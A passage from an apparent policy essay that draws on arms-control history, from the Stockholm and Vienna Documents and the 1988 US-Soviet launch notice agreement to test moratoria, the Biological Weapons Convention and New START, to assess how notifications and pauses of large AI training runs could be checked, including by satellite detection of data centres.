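Inspection was the hardest point to settle. The historical note in the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament* (1986) describes eighteen months of argument over whether the measures should be declarations or concrete duties. Agreement seemed possible only in late summer 1986, when the Soviet Union indicated that it would accept inspectors. Under the new rules, a state that doubted another's compliance could demand to inspect an area it named. The host had to reply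 within 24 hours and admit the inspectors within 36, and they could then inspect the area for 48 hours from the ground or the air. The host could not refuse, although it could close off small sensitive sites.

According to Richter, the first observation visits under these rules, in 1987, confirmed that states were complying. Inspection alone doesn't explain this compliance, because Mikhail Gorbachev was changing Soviet policy at the same time. That change also led the Soviet Union to admit inspectors.

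The Stockholm rules made an exception for exercises that came as a surprise even to the troops involved. A state had to announce these only when they began, and had to invite observers only if they lasted more than 72 hours. Darilek warned that a government could still use such exercises for intimidation. The Vienna Document, which replaced the Stockholm rules in 1990, kept the exception. In February 2014, as its forces were taking over Crimea, Russia ordered a surprise exercise of about 150,000 troops. States also exploited the thresholds. For their Zapad exercise of 2017, Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops, just below the 13,000 at which the current Vienna Document requires states to invite observers. Western governments expected several times as many.

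An AI developer could use either evasion, by splitting one large run into several that each fall below the threshold or by claiming that it had decided to start only that morning. The Stockholm Document has a useful rule for a different problem, activities that grow after they start. It counted the troops involved "at any time during the activity", so an exercise that grew past 13,000 troops became notifiable. An AI agreement could likewise require a new notice whenever a run passes the threshold or the size its developer announced.

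The Vienna Document is still formally in force for all 57 OSCE states, but Russia no longer applies it. In 2021, Ukraine used the document's crisis procedure to ask Russia to explain the forces gathering near its border. Gabriela Rosa Hernández (2023) reports in *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange* that Russia refused to answer but accepted a Swiss inspection of two border regions. Russia stopped hosting inspections in January 2022, citing the pandemic, and invaded Ukraine the next month. It then withheld its military data for 2023, arguing that the data would reach Ukraine and the Czech Republic, which had both cut back their cooperation with Russia. Sergei Shoigu, then Russia's defence minister, complained that without trust the verification system becomes a source of intelligence, the fear that begins Daley's feedback loop.

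*From crisis to strategy* (Alexander Graef, 2025) reports that Ukraine has also left the annual exchange and that nobody has used the document's crisis procedures during the war. Most other members still take part. Fifty states filed their 2023 data on time, and the German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025) reports many inspections and other measures in the rest of the region. The document therefore still works between countries that have little reason to fear each other.

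### Missile launches between Washington and Moscow

In its first few minutes, a missile test can look like the start of a nuclear attack. The earliest notification agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union covered only some launches. From 1971, each country had to announce any missile launch that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction. From 1972, each also had to warn ships and aircraft away from danger areas at sea, but did not have to give the reason.

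By 1988, American and Soviet negotiators working on a larger nuclear treaty had each drafted very similar language on launch notices. The United States suggested in mid-May that the two countries sign this provision separately, according to a White House fact sheet at the Reagan Library (1988). They signed it on 31 May.

The *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet* (1988), as printed by the U.S. Department of State, obliges each side to give at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, with no size threshold. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the impact area, and it stays valid for four days if the launch is delayed. For a submarine launch, the notifying side need only name a quarter of an ocean or a particular sea as the launch area. It also decides how large an impact area to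 declare, and it need not reveal the missile's purpose. The agreement has no inspections and no expiry date, and either side can leave with twelve months' notice.

The 1988 launch notification agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union has outlasted the larger treaties it was meant to accompany. When Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, it promised to keep sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement, according to the Westmeath Examiner's *Russia pledges to continue missile test notices under Cold War-era deal*. Sergei Karakayev, who commands Russia's missile forces, later confirmed that both countries were sending notices, according to TASS's *Russia, US notify each other on every ICBM launch*. New START expired in February 2026. In May, *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) reported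 that the notices were continuing.

Alberque and colleagues conclude from this and similar cases that modest, clearly defined notification agreements between two states last, while broad and intrusive ones often fail. A planned joint centre where American and Russian officers would have shared warning data never opened, because of disputes over missile defence and a lack of trust. The comparison is fair, but the modest agreements also faced less strain. A government testing a missile over the ocean already has to warn ships and aircraft away, and its rival will see the launch anyway, so the notice gives away very little. The agreement's long life also doesn't prove that it has prevented a war, because no one can count the false alarms that would have happened without it.

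A notice also has to reach the people who need it. In January 1995, Norway launched a large scientific rocket that Russian radar crews thought might be a missile, and the alert reached President Boris Yeltsin. Norway had told the Russian government about the launch weeks earlier, but the message never got to the radar crews. Similarly, a notice about an AI training run would be useless to an analyst watching a data centre give off heat if it stayed in a foreign ministry.

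### The Hague Code and China's selective notices

The Hague Code of Conduct, adopted in 2002, is meant to make launch notices a worldwide practice. Subscribing states promise to announce launches of ballistic missiles and of rockets that carry satellites, and to send a yearly declaration about their programmes. The Code is not legally binding, gives no one a right to inspect, sets no minimum notice period, does not define how powerful a missile must be to count, and does not cover cruise missiles. It has 145 subscribing states, but China, North Korea and Pakistan have not joined despite decades of persuasion.

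Some leading subscribers have also left gaps in their reporting. Russia stopped its voluntary launch notices for about two years because the United States and others were not sending any, according to The Moscow Times' *US Agrees to Announce Missile Launches*. The dispute appears to have been about the Code. In 2010, the United States promised to announce its commercial and NASA space launches and most of its long-range missile launches. Throughout the dispute, both countries continued to give each other full notice of long-range missile launches under the 1988 agreement. A state that notifies everyone and gets few notices back has less reason to continue than one exchanging them with a single rival.

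China would be the most important partner in any AI notification agreement with the United States, and it has been selective about giving notice of missile launches. It signed a pre-launch notification agreement with Russia in 2009 and takes part in other risk-reduction agreements, including some with India. It has refused a formal launch notification agreement with the United States, citing operational security and the risk of helping American intelligence. But when it tested an intercontinental missile over the Pacific in 2024, it notified what it called "relevant countries", including the United States.

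Alberque and colleagues see this as a potentially positive shift and want American and Chinese leaders to build on it. One notice does not establish a practice, and China accepted no duty to give another. But the notice suggests that China objects more to a standing obligation than to giving warning. That would favour starting with voluntary AI notices, even though a missing notice is much harder to interpret in a voluntary system.

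### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have fought several wars and trust each other very little, yet they have several notification agreements, including one on missile tests and one on nuclear sites. Under the missile agreement, signed in 2005, each must give at least three days' notice before the start of a five-day window in which it plans to test a surface-to-surface ballistic missile. The launch site must be at least 40 kilometres from the border or the Line of Control that divides Kashmir, and the impact area at least 75 kilometres. Neither side can inspect, but both can watch for the launch. The agreement does not cover cruise missiles. In March 2022, India accidentally fired one into Pakistan, where it crashed without killing anyone, and India did not publicly admit the mistake until two days later. An agreement on planned tests could not have prevented that accident, but the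 accident shows how much a definition limited to ballistic missiles can leave out.

In 1988, India and Pakistan signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Every 1 January, they exchange lists with the coordinates of their reactors, enrichment plants and similar facilities, regardless of size, so that both know which sites the agreement protects. The exchanges began in 1992, continued during the military standoff of 2001–2002, and were still taking place in the mid-2020s.

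This exchange is unusual because a nuclear site can sometimes be hidden. The agreement gives each government a reason to be honest, since it protects only listed sites, but a government may think a secret enrichment plant is safer if its enemy does not know about it. After the first exchange, each side reportedly suspected the other of leaving out an enrichment plant. Neither side has a right to check, and the lists are not public. More than thirty years of punctual exchanges therefore show that the practice is durable, but not that the lists are complete.

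### Declarations about biological research

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development and possession of biological weapons but has no inspections. Its members agreed in 1986 to exchange annual declarations and expanded them in 1991. Each declaration is due by 15 April and covers the previous calendar year. It lists high-containment laboratories, biological defence programmes, vaccine plants, unusual outbreaks of disease, relevant laws and any past weapons work. Although the declarations are made after the event rather than in advance, they also test whether a state will disclose a sensitive activity when nobody can check.

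Until the 2020s, fewer than half of the system's members sent a return in any given year. A member can also tick a box to state that it has nothing to declare, or nothing new. A small United Nations office collects and circulates the returns but has no mandate to judge whether they are true.

The Soviet Union filed declarations that did not mention the large secret biological weapons programme it was running. The United States also omitted several secret biodefence projects, which journalists at *The New York Times* revealed in 2001. American officials maintained that the projects were defensive and therefore legal, but because of the omissions, other members could not use the declarations to judge the projects.

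Readers of the returns could not find such omissions by themselves, because vaccine research and weapons research use the same fermenters, freezers and strains of bacteria. A laboratory needs neither a large site nor a distinctive building, and its work involves no single event that a satellite could record. A country that is hiding relevant laboratories can submit the same blank return as a country that has none.

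### Activities that reveal themselves

This record suggests that notification works only for activities the other side would see anyway. The other side learns of a false or missing missile launch notice within minutes of the launch, but it may never learn of a false or missing notice about biological research. In the detection condition set out earlier, p is close to 1 for an unannounced launch and close to 0 for an undeclared laboratory.

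Seeing that an activity is taking place is not the same as being able to check what a notice claims about it:

| Activity | Would a rival see it unaided? | Could a rival check the details of a notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range missile launch | Almost always | Date, launch area and impact area |
| Large military exercise | Usually | Area and dates, troop numbers only roughly, purpose hardly |
| Nuclear installation | Often | Location, but not all the work inside |
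| Biological research | Rarely | Very little |

A large training run has most in common with a military exercise. Observers can tell from a data centre's heat that it is busy, but not whether it is training a model, just as they can tell from columns of tanks that an army is moving, but not whether it will go home afterwards. They could therefore check the date and location given in a notice of a training run, but could check its stated size much less well.

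The simple rule explains the launch notices and the biological returns well, but military exercises less well. Zapad 81 and the Russian build-up of 2021 were both plainly visible, yet Moscow gave poor notice of the first and refused to explain the second. Other governments can detect a bad notice when the activity is visible, but that does not make the sender want to give a good one. On both occasions Moscow gained something from leaving its neighbours uncertain. With missile tests, each government wants the other to know that its launch is harmless, because it would be the target of any mistaken response.

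The incentive to reassure therefore matters at least as much as visibility, and with AI, governments may or may not have that incentive. A government that feared an emergency response by its rival would want to explain a busy data centre, but one that wanted to look further ahead than it was, or to hide how far behind it had fallen, might prefer not to.

### Habit and informative silence

Notices may also be useful for activities that others cannot observe, because once notices are routine, a break in the routine is informative. Darilek similarly argues that the Stockholm rules would force an attacker either to comply, which would hamper or expose its preparations, or to refuse, which would itself be a warning. Russia's withdrawal from the Vienna Document's inspections a few weeks before it invaded Ukraine fits this argument, although its troops were already visible and some governments had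 been warning of an invasion for weeks.

A missing return is stronger evidence of a violation when honest states rarely fail to file. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a state is running a banned programme, and that a violator would file a false return 80 percent of the time. If honest states file 98 percent of the time, a missing return raises the chance of a violation from 5 to about 34 percent. If honest states file only half the time, as under the Biological Weapons Convention, a missing return lowers it to about 2 percent, because honest states then fail to file more often than violators do. These figures are illustrative, but they show how poor participation both withheld information and made a missing return useless as a warning sign.

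A missing message is also informative only if others can tell that one was due. Officials noticed Russia's missing military data within weeks because all participants had to file by 15 December. A launch notice has no due date, but the launch itself shows that one should have arrived. If developers had to give notice only before starting a covered training run, a missing notice for a well-hidden run would not stand out, because receiving no notice would be normal. An agreement could solve this by requiring every participating developer to send a message each month, even when it has nothing to announce, so that a missing message would be obvious at once.

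The weakness of notification is that a violator can send a false one. The Soviet Union submitted false biological returns, and their regularity may have made them more reassuring than silence. A false return does create a written claim that a defector, a leak or a later government can contradict, and it may turn a disputed omission into a plain lie. That makes the eventual penalty larger but does not speed up discovery. The full extent of the Soviet programme became known only after defectors described it.

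## The historical record of pauses and limits without inspection

Pauses and limits are harder to sustain without inspection than notification is, but governments have repeatedly promised them since 1958, for nuclear tests, warheads and biological weapons. In 1974, a group of biologists made a similar promise about some of their own experiments. Most of these promises held at least roughly, but usually because the parties had little to gain by cheating.

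### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

By 1958, only the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had tested nuclear weapons. The United States and Britain offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October, when talks on a test ban would open in Geneva, provided the Soviet Union did the same. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November and then stopped too. The pause had no treaty and no inspectors. When the American pledge ran out at the end of 1959, President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, promised not to test unless the Western powers did.

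A test in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris that aircraft can collect thousands of kilometres away, so none of the three could have hidden one. Small underground tests were harder to detect, and in August 1961 a panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky told President Kennedy that it could not determine whether the Soviet Union had been testing in secret. The list of Soviet tests that Russia published in 1996 has no entries between November 1958 and September 1961, so there were probably no secret tests.

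Meanwhile, American scientists at Los Alamos ran about 35 experiments in which bomb material released less nuclear energy than a pound of TNT. The Eisenhower administration had decided that these did not count as tests. The Soviet Union could not have detected them, and the public learned of them only in the 1980s.

France had not promised to stop testing, and it exploded four nuclear bombs in the Algerian Sahara between February 1960 and April 1961. The Soviet government complained that the Western alliance was still testing through France. On 30 August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and two days later it did. It set off more than fifty explosions in about two months, including the largest in history. The United States responded with an underground test within two weeks, but it was not ready to test in the atmosphere again until April 1962.

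It is debatable whether this was a breach, since a Western power had tested and the United States had declared itself free to do so. The Soviet Union prepared in secret, though it did not hide the tests themselves. A series of that size takes months to arrange, so Soviet engineers must have been working on it while Soviet diplomats were negotiating in Geneva. That preparation gave the Soviet Union a lead of almost eight months in atmospheric testing. In the detection condition, p was close to 1, but the gain that remained after detection was still large because the United States needed so long to restart. Kennedy said in March 1962 that the United States had learned "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

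A developer could do the same under an AI pause. It could install chips, collect data and test its code on small runs without breaking a promise to pause large ones, then openly withdraw and start training the next day.

### Three inspections or seven

Kennedy's government again sought a treaty with inspectors. By early 1963, as Daley recounts, Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year and Washington was asking for seven, down from about twenty in 1960. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would look for evidence at the site. Moscow wanted few visits because inspectors could also see things unrelated to testing.

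Science could not settle how many inspections were enough. If instruments recorded a hundred unexplained tremors a year in the Soviet Union, three random visits would have a 3 percent chance of reaching the site of a single secret test, and seven would have a 7 percent chance. Inspectors would have improved those odds by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but how much depended on how well the violator had disguised its test. A violator could muffle the shock by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of these disputes, notes that opponents of a ban assumed geology and engineering that favoured the violator, while supporters stressed how hard such a test would be to carry out.

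The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The governments avoided the need for inspections by leaving out underground tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union never again tested in the prohibited environments, but all three continued underground, where the two superpowers carried out more than a thousand further tests. The treaty therefore reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the arms race.

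Some underground explosions leaked debris across a border, which the treaty also forbids. The United States and the Soviet Union protested to each other about these leaks, but neither withdrew. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, but neither superpower resumed atmospheric testing in response. Both could learn most of what they needed from underground tests, so they gave up little by complying.

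### A visible Soviet breach and a hidden one

Lamberth and Scharre point out that the United States and the Soviet Union relied on their own intelligence to check their first missile treaties of the 1970s, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. That treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards. In 1983, American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The Soviet government maintained that the radar was for tracking objects in space. In 1989 it admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar, which had never operated.

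Satellites found the building quickly, but the argument about its purpose lasted six years. Moscow gained nothing from the delay because the radar was still unfinished. A busy AI data centre could cause a similar argument, but the model might be finished in a month.

Biological weapons programmes had no such building for a satellite to find. The United States renounced the weapons unilaterally in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention extended the ban to all its members from 1975. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Negotiators later tried to add inspections but failed, partly because American drug companies wanted to protect their trade secrets and partly, as Daley notes, because of disputes over biodefence and export controls.

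The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme while it was signing and ratifying the ban. Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, eventually employed tens of thousands of people, and the programme prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and although the American government voiced suspicions in 1980, some respected Western scientists found the Soviet account plausible. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, seventeen years after the treaty took effect.

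The Soviet Union never used these weapons in war, so the programme's military value is hard to judge, but the damage it did to the treaty is clearer. Defectors also reported that many Soviet officials had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The United States had in fact stopped, but it had no convincing way to show this. When nobody can detect a breach, an honest state cannot reassure its rival, and the rival can use its suspicion to justify its own violation.

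### The reciprocal cuts of 1991 and 1992

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range land missiles. It would also take short-range nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. He invited the Soviet Union to follow but did not wait for an answer. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them in January 1992. These Presidential Nuclear Initiatives had no treaty text, no inspections and no agreed exchange of data. American forces had withdrawn the weapons covered by Bush's announcement by the following summer, whereas the first treaty to reduce long-range weapons had taken nine years to negotiate.

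Outsiders could see only part of what Russia did, because short-range warheads are small and a storage bunker looks the same from above whether it is full or empty. In 2004, Stephen Rademaker, an American assistant secretary of state, said he was considerably concerned that Russia had not entirely fulfilled its commitments. The Russian foreign ministry replied that the initiatives had been gestures of goodwill, not obligations. Independent analysts think that Russia's stock of short-range warheads fell from well over ten thousand in 1991 to between one and two thousand, so it seems to have carried out most of the promised cuts.

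The circumstances were unusually favourable. A coup against Gorbachev had failed in August 1991 and the Soviet Union was breaking up, so both governments feared that Moscow would lose control of small nuclear weapons scattered across a dozen republics. Moscow wanted them back in Russia whatever Washington did. No firmer agreement followed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), the Obama, Trump and Biden administrations all tried and failed to negotiate verifiable limits on these weapons. In 2023, Vladimir Putin said that Russia had placed some in Belarus, from which it had removed them three decades earlier.

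### Test moratoria since the 1990s

The major nuclear powers stopped nuclear testing one at a time. Russia's foreign ministry dates the country's voluntary moratorium to 1990, according to Interfax's *МИД отметил, что РФ продолжает соблюдать свой добровольный мораторий на ядерные испытания*. Britain last tested in 1991 and the United States in 1992. France declared a moratorium in 1992, openly broke it with six tests in 1995 and 1996, then stopped for good. China's last acknowledged test was in July 1996.

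The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, opened for signature that September, prohibits all nuclear explosions and provides for on-site inspections. It cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, and several, including the United States and China, have not. Until then, no inspections can take place under it, and states have no legal duty to pass on data from the monitoring stations, as Kommersant's *МИД РФ счел «туманными» перспективы вступления в силу запрета ядерных испытаний* explains. The stations still operate, detecting shocks in the ground, the sea and the air and sampling for radioactive particles. Daley traces the system to an international group of scientists who spent two decades developing and testing its methods, mostly before governments had agreed on a treaty.

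Governments can now detect far more nuclear testing from outside a country's territory than they could in 1963. The international monitoring network detected all six of North Korea's tests between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which had a yield of less than a kiloton. Neither those tests nor India's and Pakistan's in 1998 led the five older nuclear powers to resume testing. These powers had much larger arsenals and did not need to match a newcomer.

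The remaining doubts concern very small or muffled explosions. American officials allege that China has tested in secret, using the decoupling technique that troubled the negotiators of 1963. In October 2025, President Trump said that the United States would prepare to resume testing so as to be on equal terms with Russia and China. Putin replied that Russia had no plans to test but would respond if the United States or another state did. Kommersant reported that Russia's defence ministry and nuclear corporation had received orders to ready the Arctic test site of Novaya Zemlya in case testing resumed. In September 2026, Russia's foreign ministry still maintained that the country was keeping its moratorium and called the American accusations baseless.

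The United States has since tried to get better at detecting hidden nuclear tests and to gain access to Chinese nuclear sites. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an experiment with conventional explosives meant to help American analysts recognise a muffled nuclear test. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report of confidential talks with Beijing. According to Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, Chinese officials were the first to suggest reciprocal visits to nuclear laboratories, and the Americans were open to discussing test sites as well. These talks are informal and preliminary.

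The nuclear test moratoria have clearly held for explosions large enough to threaten a city, but nobody outside the governments concerned can be sure that they have held for tiny ones. China has a stronger temptation to conduct small tests than the United States because it could learn more from them. It has data from only about 45 tests, while the United States has data from more than a thousand.

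### New START without its inspectors

New START is the most instructive case because inspections stopped while the limits stayed in force. The treaty took effect in February 2011 and limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Both countries had met the limits by the deadline of February 2018. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, counts 18 on-site inspections and hundreds of notifications a year while the system was working.

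The warhead limit was the hard one to check, because satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone. According to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), inspectors arriving at a base received a declaration of how many warheads each deployed missile carried, then picked one missile and counted its warheads. They could do this for up to ten missiles a year. The hosts could not know which missile the inspectors would choose, so any false declaration risked detection. If one missile in ten had carried undeclared warheads, ten random checks would have had about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one of them.

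The two governments agreed to halt inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. The United States tried to restart them in the second half of 2022, but Russia refused. In February 2023, Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation, citing American support for Ukraine, but said it would continue to respect the limits. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that, for Russia to resume full participation, he required the United States to end its support for Ukraine and bring the British and French arsenals into the talks.

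On 28 February 2023, the day it gave formal notice of suspension, Russia stopped sending any of the notifications that New START required. The United States withheld its own half-yearly data in response and stopped its notifications on 1 June. Each side knew less about the other as a result, and the American countermeasures did not bring Russia back. The only regular notices that continued were of missile launches, under a separate 1988 agreement.

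#### What Washington could still tell

For 2024, the State Department could not certify that Russia was complying with New START. It had high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale, but judged that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number at times. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* contrasts this wording with that of an earlier report. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's fact sheet *The End of New START* notes that three reports in a row had failed to confirm compliance with the warhead limit, though none had detected a breakout.

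The State Department said it had lost the half-yearly figures that gave it a baseline, along with the notifications that showed, between those figures, when a missile went into storage or a submarine began long maintenance. Either event changes the number of deployed warheads. Without this information, analysts had to work forward from an old count, which became less reliable with each unreported movement. The United States could raise its doubts with Russia, but as late as December 2024 Russia declined to discuss them and repeated that it would keep to the limits.

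The department conceded that inspections would not have removed all uncertainty. They cover a sample of missiles on a few days of the year. The department also concluded that Russia's violations did not threaten American security. An excess of 50 warheads would be only about 3 percent of the limit, and neither country could do much with 50 more when each already had some 1,500. National intelligence could therefore rule out a militarily significant breach, but not a smaller one that still broke the treaty.

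Russia may have kept its promise, fully or nearly so, because the United States could have seen a large breach and easily responded. The Congressional Research Service notes that both countries have reserve warheads that they could load onto existing missiles. The Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* reports that Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators of New START, warned senators that Russia could get ahead if both countries started loading them. If she is right, the limit restrained Russia more than the United States, which makes Russia's apparent compliance more impressive. But Russia was also fighting a costly war in Ukraine and had little reason to want an arms race as well.

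#### After the treaty

In September 2025, Russia offered to keep New START's central limits, without verification, for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump first said the idea sounded good to him. In January 2026 he told *The New York Times* that if the treaty expired, it expired. It expired on 5 February, and that day he called for a new and better treaty instead of an extension.

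For the next few weeks it was unclear whether any promise existed. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments talked. On 11 February, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did (Associated Press, *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*, 2026). Later that month, an American official said he knew of no informal understanding to maintain the limits (Antiwar.com, *State Department Official*).

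The same official, Christopher Yeaw, gave Washington's reasons for letting the treaty lapse. According to RFE/RL, he divided American, Russian and Chinese nuclear forces into six groups, long-range and shorter-range weapons for each country, and objected that New START had covered only two of them. China's stockpile has nearly tripled since 2020 to a little over 600 warheads, and the Pentagon expects it to reach 1,000 by 2030. France was a similar outsider in 1960, but its four tests threatened neither superpower, whereas China's growth gives the United States a reason to want more weapons regardless of what Russia does.

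Six months after the expiry, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) cited a source as saying that the two countries were holding no dialogue and that Russia saw no point in making new proposals. On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and issued a declaration promising talks on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), and Putin said the declaration would not force anyone to comply. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps towards limits in the declaration, but noted that Xi omitted China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate. However, Trump told Fox News that morning that China wanted the United States to give up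 2,000 weapons in return for China stopping its build-up.

Russia's pledge is fragile because it remains conditional on American restraint, which Moscow has to judge without inspections or data. If Russian analysts mistook the routine servicing of American missiles for the loading of extra warheads, Russia could consider itself released even though the United States had added none. Lamberth and Scharre describe how an accident ended a similar mutual restraint in 1940. Britain and Germany had been avoiding each other's cities until German bombers strayed off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in response, and Hitler then ordered the Blitz.

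### Biologists stop their own experiments

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, the new technique of joining genes from different organisms. They asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until someone had assessed the dangers. One kind gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other inserted genes from animal viruses into bacteria. In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and recommended that most of the work resume under graded safety precautions. In 1976, the American National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into rules for the laboratories it funded.

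No one inspected any laboratory during those seven months, and no breach has come to light. Few groups had mastered the technique, and most of them knew each other. A scientist who cheated would have gained little, because credit comes from publishing, and a paper on a forbidden experiment would have revealed the breach. The pause was also short, and the scientists subject to it helped decide how it would end.

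Competition soon tested the rules that followed. In 1977, researchers in San Francisco were racing others to copy the gene for insulin, which had commercial value, and used a carrier for the gene that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified. They later destroyed the material, but the episode did not become public for some months. Today's AI developers resemble the insulin teams more than Berg's colleagues, since a company can earn money from a model without disclosing when or how the model was trained.

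Soviet scientists attended Asilomar too. Around the same time, their government was setting up Biopreparat, partly to apply the new genetics to weapons. Nothing indicates that Soviet laboratories carried out the postponed experiments during those months, but if they had, the scientists in California could not have known.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Could others see a breach? | Gain from cheating | Parties | Duration |
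|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958 | Yes in the air, not reliably underground | Large: months of head start | Three, with France outside | 34 months |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Almost always | Small, because underground tests stayed legal | Three at first, with France and China outside | Since 1963 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Yes, though purpose was disputed | Small until the radar worked | Two | 1972–2002 |
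| Biological Weapons Convention | Rarely | Uncertain, but attractive to Moscow | More than 180 today | Since 1975, with a secret Soviet breach from the start |
| Cuts of 1991–1992 | Only in part | Small | Two | Since 1991, completion doubtful |
| Test moratoria since the 1990s | Yes, except very small explosions | Small for the United States, perhaps larger for China | Five older nuclear powers | About 30 years |
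| New START without inspections | Large breach yes, small breach no | Small | Two | 2020–2026 |
| Recombinant DNA pause | Mainly through publication | Small | A few research groups | 7 months |

Visibility alone does not explain these results. Moscow went ahead with its 1961 tests, which everyone could see, because it considered the head start worth the reaction. Among limits on visible activities, those that lasted longest left each side another way to get most of what it wanted. Lamberth and Scharre looked at a wider set of weapons and similarly concluded that arms control succeeds most often when the weapons are not especially valuable. They also found that it helps if few countries have to agree and if the rule is a simple ban. A pause on large training runs could have few parties and a simple rule, but it would cover something both Washington and Beijing consider very valuable.

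Eight cases are too few for statistics, and they are not independent, since Moscow was a party to all but the scientists' pause. The record also leaves out every breach that nobody discovered, which makes promises about hidden activities look better kept than they are. Suppose that states made twenty promises about visible activities and broke five, and made twenty about hidden activities and broke ten. If outsiders learned of 95 percent of the visible breaches and 20 percent of the hidden ones, historians would count about five failures in the first group and two in the second, and would wrongly conclude that states keep promises about hidden activities more often.

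Much of what historians know about Soviet cheating came from defectors and from the government that replaced and disowned the Soviet one. Countries whose governments have not fallen have had fewer such disclosures. In 1988, three decades after the moratorium began, a historian would have had strong suspicions but little proof that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention, and would have known few details of the Los Alamos experiments. The clean records of the recombinant DNA pause and of the smallest nuclear tests deserve the same caution, because violations may not have come to light.

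The record is also biased because governments mostly sign limits they expect to be able to check or don't mind keeping, so the surviving agreements are the easier ones. The good record of the 1963 treaty depends on the decision to exclude underground tests. If the three governments had also banned those, with no inspectors and only the seismographs of the time, the treaty would be a much closer precedent for an AI pause, but it might have lasted no longer than the moratorium before it.

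## What rivals can see from outside, and what a hidden run would gain

Outsiders can usually find a large data centre and estimate its power, but they cannot tell whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions. Negotiators of the 1963 test ban had a similar problem, because seismographs could record a tremor but could not always show whether a bomb had caused it. Outsiders may not find small or deliberately hidden data centres at all.

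### Finding the sites

Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a large AI data centre needs a lot of visible cooling equipment. The research group Epoch AI explains in its *Methodology* how it recognises these sites for its public inventory. Its analysts look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation. In China a plain building often covers the substation, but the cables coming out of it remain visible. The analysts count and measure the cooling units to estimate how much power the site can use.

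The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* applied such methods to two sites. In October 2024, the builder of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that it would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but satellite images from August 2025 showed part of the main building's foundations still exposed. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, Epoch's cooling method gave an estimated capacity of 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300. Aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at the site when xAI had permits for 15, and the company removed the extra ones after public complaints.

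Outsiders can therefore catch some broken promises, but an estimate that ranges from 200 to 500 MW is too imprecise to check the size given in a notice. The study also found that satellite images are better for tracking construction than activity at a finished site. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, so a rival has plenty of time to notice a large new site before anyone can train a model there.

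Smaller sites are harder to recognise. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) measures size in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the same as each chip in the invented data centre.

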